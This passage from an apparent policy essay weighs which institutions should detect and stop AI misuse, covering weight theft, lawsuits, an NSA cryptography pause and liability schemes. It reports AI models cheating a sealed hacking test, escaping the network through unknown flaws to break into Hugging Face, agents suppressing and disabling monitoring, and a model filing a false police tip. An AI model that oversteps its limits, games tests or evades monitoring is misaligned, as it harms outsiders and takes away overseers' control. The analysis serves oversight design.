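| China | No, since Larkspur doesn't operate there | No deadline |

Larkspur therefore has to tell officials in Brussels within five days, but doesn't have to tell officials in its own state. Other American laws, such as those on securities or personal data, might still require a notice. An earlier New York State Senate text would have covered the theft if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which could have included the forum members' use of Mythos Preview. The amendments removed both provisions.

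A lawyer might dispute even the European duty. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm such as a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The Code explicitly names the theft of weights, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict. The AI Office could reply that losing weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars is serious harm to property. It probably has the better argument, and few companies would want to be the first to test it. The outcome is much less certain for a company that never signed the Code.

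Suppose Larkspur's published plan promised that two people would approve any copying of the weights, but managers switched that control off, which let the thief succeed. Larkspur would then have broken California's SB 53 and could owe up to $1 million. But it has no duty to report the theft that would reveal the violation, so the attorney general may learn of it only if an employee comes forward.

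Suppose that on March 22 a criminal gang uses the stolen model to attack a hospital, injuring a patient, and Larkspur learns of it the same day. The theft has now led to bodily injury, so Larkspur must report it to New York by March 25 and to California by April 6, five weeks after it discovered the theft. If more patients are in immediate danger, Larkspur must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. A report on March 1 could have given hospitals three weeks to prepare.

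This assumes that Larkspur finds out whose model the gang used. Larkspur gets no logs from the stolen copy, and the hospital may know only that the attack was fast and skilful. If Larkspur has no reason to connect the attack to the theft, neither state's deadline starts.

The Code has a similar problem when the thief takes the weights from a host. Its five-day deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and the host has no duty of its own under the Code or either state law. If Larkspur's host were as slow to tell its customers as Fireworks AI was, the AI Office could receive a report that met the deadline but arrived five weeks after the theft.

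## Which institution should be accountable?

If a thief copied Larkspur's weights, no American official would have the job of finding out. Several institutions could take that job on, and four questions help in choosing between them:

- Can it see the misuse?
- Can it stop the misuse quickly?
- Does it have a reason to?
- Can anyone make it answer for failing?

The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face is the best real case for trying these tests, although no person directed it.

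### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. According to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, the models were given a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment with no internet access, but they cheated. They used previously unknown software flaws to move across OpenAI's network until they reached a computer with internet access. They inferred that the answers were at Hugging Face, where developers share models, data and tests, and broke in using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. California's lawyers later said the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

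This was a malfunction, not misuse, but the same companies and officials would have had to notice and stop the models if a thief had been directing them. The developer also has a harder time blaming someone else because no criminal was involved.

Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, repaired the flaws, reported the attack to law enforcement and described it publicly. CNAS thinks OpenAI did not know its models had escaped until it read that account, about a week after the event. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data presumably refers to its own customers.

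OpenAI was in the best position to see the attack and could have shut the agents down in minutes, but it was unaware of the attack. Hugging Face knew about it but could only protect its own servers, and may not have known whose agents they were. No part of the US government oversaw models that a company used only internally, so no official was likely to connect the two companies.

Hugging Face noticed the damage, but in another July incident nobody did. During internal use or testing, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed such incidents on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month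 delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The tip did little harm, but a false tip that detectives believed could have led them to pursue an innocent person. The police could not have known that a model wrote the tip. Only Anthropic's records could show that, so a system that relies on victims to report incidents would have missed this one.

### Twelve candidates

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and assume that the institution already knows about the misuse.

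| Candidate | What it can see | How quickly it can act | Its motive | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything on its own servers, if it looks | Minutes | Public incidents hurt it; hidden ones may not | Regulators, courts, customers |
| Host | Accounts and traffic on its servers | Minutes | Weak when a customer pays for the stolen use | Mostly its customers |
| Deployer | How people use its product | Minutes, for that product | Strong if its own customers are the victims | Customers, sector regulators |
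| User | One account and its bill | Minutes, for that account | Strong for a victim, absent for an attacker | Police, courts |
| Security agency | Foreign attackers, and what companies tell it | Days, by request or through another department | Strong against foreign states, but it may want to exploit a flaw itself | Officials and legislators, mostly in private |
| Technical institute (CAISI) | Models that companies submit | It can only advise | Strong, but it needs the companies' goodwill | Commerce Department, Congress |
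| New regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Hours or days, if the law allows urgent orders | Strong if misuse is its main job | Legislature, courts |
| Existing sector regulators | Harm at banks, hospitals and so on | Days, for firms they oversee | Strong within their sector | Legislature, courts |
| US states | Reports, complaints and files they can demand | Usually months | Strong when residents are at risk | Voters, courts |
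| EU AI Office | Documents and models it asks for | Weeks or more, since it prefers to start with talks | Strong for harm in Europe | EU courts, European Parliament |
| Courts | What the parties show them | Days for an urgent order, years for a trial | None until someone sues | Higher courts |
| International body | What its members share | Nobody has given one the power | Depends on its members | Its members |

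Developers are the first line of defence, but they don't always have a strong incentive to disclose incidents. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, who points out that companies face strong pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders but can hide one that stays inside their own systems. An OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while". In July, Hugging Face's public account made it impossible for OpenAI to keep quiet. If the agents had not got beyond OpenAI's own network, outsiders might never have found out.

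A host has even less reason to look for stolen access, since the customer usually pays the bill. A deployer can often recognise misuse that neither the host nor the developer would notice. For example, a shop knows that its customer-service assistant should not be writing code to scan other companies' networks, but the developer sees an ordinary programming request. Users can protect their passwords and check their bills, but it makes little sense to hold them responsible for flaws in a system they can't inspect.

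Sector regulators already have legal powers and staff who know their industries. A bank supervisor that finds an AI agent paying invoices without approval can order the bank to stop using it that way. But Hugging Face is outside sectors such as banking and health care, and even a regulator responsible for the victim would have no power over the developer. The EU AI Office has power over developers, though perhaps not over models they are still testing.

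CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, has the right kind of expertise but too little money. According to CNAS, it receives about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, $10 million pays for 25 people and leaves nothing for computing. Matching the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at big banks would take 45 to 120 supervisors, who would cost $18 million to $48 million a year at the same rate. Three research organisations have recommended budgets for CAISI of between $59 million and $100 million, which would cover those teams and leave at least $11 million for computing. CAISI would still need a law to give it the power to issue orders, and some companies might then stop sharing things voluntarily.

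An international body could help when an attack crosses borders, as nearly all serious ones do. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can enter a country's nuclear facilities because its government has agreed to let them in. The United States and China, already at odds over distillation, are unlikely to open their leading developers to foreign inspectors soon. A shared channel for warning of attacks is more realistic, but someone in each country would still have to act on the warnings.

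### California goes to court

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it, making California the first American government to take OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to Bonta's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes the same allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment.

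The suit alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, ignored warning signs and developed dangerous models without enough monitoring, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. It also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as a factory that pollutes a river. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

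Bonta also cites OpenAI's own research. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is awkward for OpenAI, but if a court punished it for publishing such findings, every developer would be encouraged to publish less. The alleged gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 is a better basis for holding OpenAI accountable, if the two figures count the same thing.

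OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. Anthropic's false tip in Philadelphia supports the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but other companies' accidents have no bearing on the allegation that OpenAI misled the public.

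The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court might instead count misleading statements or the people they reached, which could make the total much larger. Either way, the orders would matter more than the penalty, because a judge could keep checking whether OpenAI obeyed them.

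The state investigated well. It sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on September 30 and sued 47 days later, with figures that the public had not seen. It also had the unusual advantage of a binding agreement with the company. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes how OpenAI made security commitments in that 2025 agreement in return for approval of its restructuring. These included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta's office is also building its own AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

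But the suit came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed an attack that lasted two and a half days, and a trial could take years. An order would bind only OpenAI unless the state also sued its rivals. Bonta answers to voters, which gives his office a reason to act but also to prefer famous defendants. Lawsuits are too slow to catch 700 agents over a weekend, but they work well for establishing what happened and who should pay for it.

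### The NSA asks for a pause

The National Security Agency (NSA) can act much faster, but outsiders can barely check what it does. The agency breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency.

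*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google raised the subject with the NSA and CAISI, telling them they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and a thief would need only the idea, not the model weights.

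Accounts of what happened next differ. Reuters reported that all three companies had paused such work. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November, again citing unnamed sources. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive, not a request. The NSA disputes the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The public therefore can't tell whether the agency gave an order, made a request or did something in between.

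The agency may be planning to go further, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes one proposal to require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, and another to give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The agency might also limit ordinary customers' use of AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.

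The NSA needs no special legal authority to make a request that a company can refuse, but it would need such authority to make clearances compulsory. Under Executive Order 14409, the June order behind the government's voluntary model reviews, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. But the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this process authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. The order does not mention clearances for researchers or control over their findings. Any such power would have to come from another law, and Democracy Now!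 reports that it is unclear which one.

The scheme is voluntary, but developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and the public can't comment on them. VandeHei compares the NSA's private scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime" in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

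Refusing may also be risky. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the department ended the measure 18 days later, on June 30. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. A company that remembers this episode will be more reluctant to refuse a request from another agency.

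There is a good case for involving the NSA. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis, and regards the intervention as "smart, proactive thinking". If a weakness would expose bank accounts everywhere, it is sensible to keep it quiet while people repair the damage, as security researchers routinely do with ordinary software flaws.

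Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, replies that restricting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed, because someone else will find them. This objection is strong against an indefinite pause, especially one that also stops academics, but weaker against a delay of a few weeks to protect users from a weakness researchers have already found.

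The NSA's two jobs also conflict. A code-breaking agency that learns of a weakness first may want to use it for a while before anyone repairs it. The NSA did warn the public in early December to move to newer encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected, but only a small circle can check what it does with the next discovery. The NSA should therefore find threats and advise on them, while a civilian body that must give written reasons should issue any orders. Where the reasons must stay secret, judges with security clearances could review them, as they already do for some surveillance.

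### Who should pay, and who should check?

If neither lawsuits nor a security agency is enough, something else has to make developers careful. The proposals differ mainly in whether they rely on officials, private firms or the threat of paying damages.

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating large developers as whole companies. They say the usual trigger for regulation, the computing power used to train a model, is already unreliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a proposed Californian law. It is also hard to define what counts as training. For example, if a run fails halfway and the company restarts it from a saved copy, it is unclear whether the lost work should count twice. Annual spending on AI research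 would be easier to measure and harder to game.

The Hugging Face attack supports this approach. A rule that applied only after release would have missed the unreleased model, whereas a rule for the company would cover its test environments, monitoring and staff. However, a small firm might build something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger model, and escape the law because it spent too little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses still have some role. Dangerous abilities have also usually appeared first at companies that spend heavily, so watching five to ten American companies would at least give everyone else some warning.

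Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private bodies certify AI developers. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. The government would instead authorise and oversee several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking. If a developer chose to join and a certifier confirmed that it met a high standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model could no longer sue the developer for compensation under tort law.

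Competition between certifiers might help them keep up with the technology. It could also reward the most lenient one, as happened with the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before 2008. Ball's main safeguard against this is government oversight of the certifiers. The government can credibly threaten to close a lenient certifier only if it has enough experts to recognise leniency, so the proposal needs some of the same expensive staff as a public supervisor.

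Victims of misuse pose a harder problem. Someone who loses $50,000 to an AI-assisted fraud can rarely find the criminal, and under this system could not sue the certified developer either. Ball could reply that such a victim seldom wins today, because it is hard to prove which model the criminal used. But the proposal works best if developers fear being sued. If they seldom lose these cases, protection from them is worth little, and few companies will accept inspections to get it.

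The protection would not have helped OpenAI in July, because no customer misused its models. Ball also leaves consumer-protection laws in place, and California is using one.

Strict liability would make developers more afraid of lawsuits. Normally a victim has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was, a rule that American courts already apply to activities such as blasting with explosives. The developer then has to work out for itself which precautions are worth buying:

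most it will spend = fall in the chance of harm × what it would have to pay × chance that victims can trace the harm

Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion, and better monitoring would cut its likelihood from 2% a year to 1%. If victims can always trace the harm to the developer, the developer will spend up to $10 million a year on monitoring, even if no official knows anything about monitoring. But if they can trace it only one time in ten, the spending limit falls to $1 million. If the developer also has only $200 million in assets, the limit falls to $200,000, which is far too little.

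Courts could correct for untraceable harm by multiplying the damages, in this case by ten. Compulsory insurance could cover what the developer can't pay, if insurers can price such rare losses. Making a developer pay for every crime its customers commit would also be unfair, and might lead it to turn away honest security testers whose requests look like those of criminals. Strict liability could instead apply only when a developer loses control of its own model, through theft, a break-in or an escape from a test. Hugging Face could then claim its losses without proving that the developer had been careless, but victims of ordinary customers would still have to prove it.

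Strict liability and certification could therefore work together, since one covers a developer's loss of control and the other its customers' misuse. Neither enables anyone to interrupt an attack. A supervisor with a right to inside information could do that, as Wills proposes, but the public might struggle to tell whether it was doing its job. A law requiring the supervisor to publish performance figures could reduce that problem. If VandeHei is right, officials in Washington already quietly hold back models at their own discretion. An openly established supervisor would at least have legal limits and a head whom Congress could question.

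### Sharing the work but not the blame

Developers and hosts should remain responsible for stopping misuse on their own servers, because nobody else can act within minutes. They should also have to report stolen weights, unauthorised access and escapes from tests within about three days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Deployers should set sensible limits on what their agents can do, and sector regulators can check those limits. The NSA can supply intelligence about foreign attackers, while CAISI designs the test attacks and measures how many of them companies catch. States and courts can pursue deception and compensate victims. The EU would keep its own powers over models on its market.

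With so many institutions involved, each could plausibly say after a disaster that another should have acted. One civilian regulator should therefore receive every report and be accountable for oversight as a whole. It could ask CAISI or the NSA to do the technical work, but if nobody tested a company's monitoring, the regulator's head would have to explain why to Congress. To fulfill this responsibility, the regulator would need the power to question company staff and issue urgent, short-term orders that a court could review.

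A regulator that is blamed only for disasters will be tempted to delay every release. It should therefore publish how long its orders delayed releases and how long incidents went unnoticed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers, so the regulator should leave most of those details with the companies.

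Congress would have to create this body, and the AI Safety Board proposed in the Schatz–Warner bill could fill the role. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on June 25, would make companies disclose significant incidents, a smaller step that would probably be easier to pass. Until Congress creates such a body, the EU AI Office and California's attorney general are the closest substitutes, but neither can protect the whole United States.

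If such a regulator had existed last July, Hugging Face could have called it on the day it found the intruders. The regulator would not have known whose agents they were either, but it could have asked each of the five to ten leading American developers to search its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face. OpenAI might then have found its agents that day instead of a week later. The Philadelphia tip would have needed a different approach, because the police had nothing to report. The regulator would have had to require Anthropic to check where its models went on the internet during tests, and then test those checks by occasionally sending a model somewhere it shouldn't go to see whether anyone noticed.
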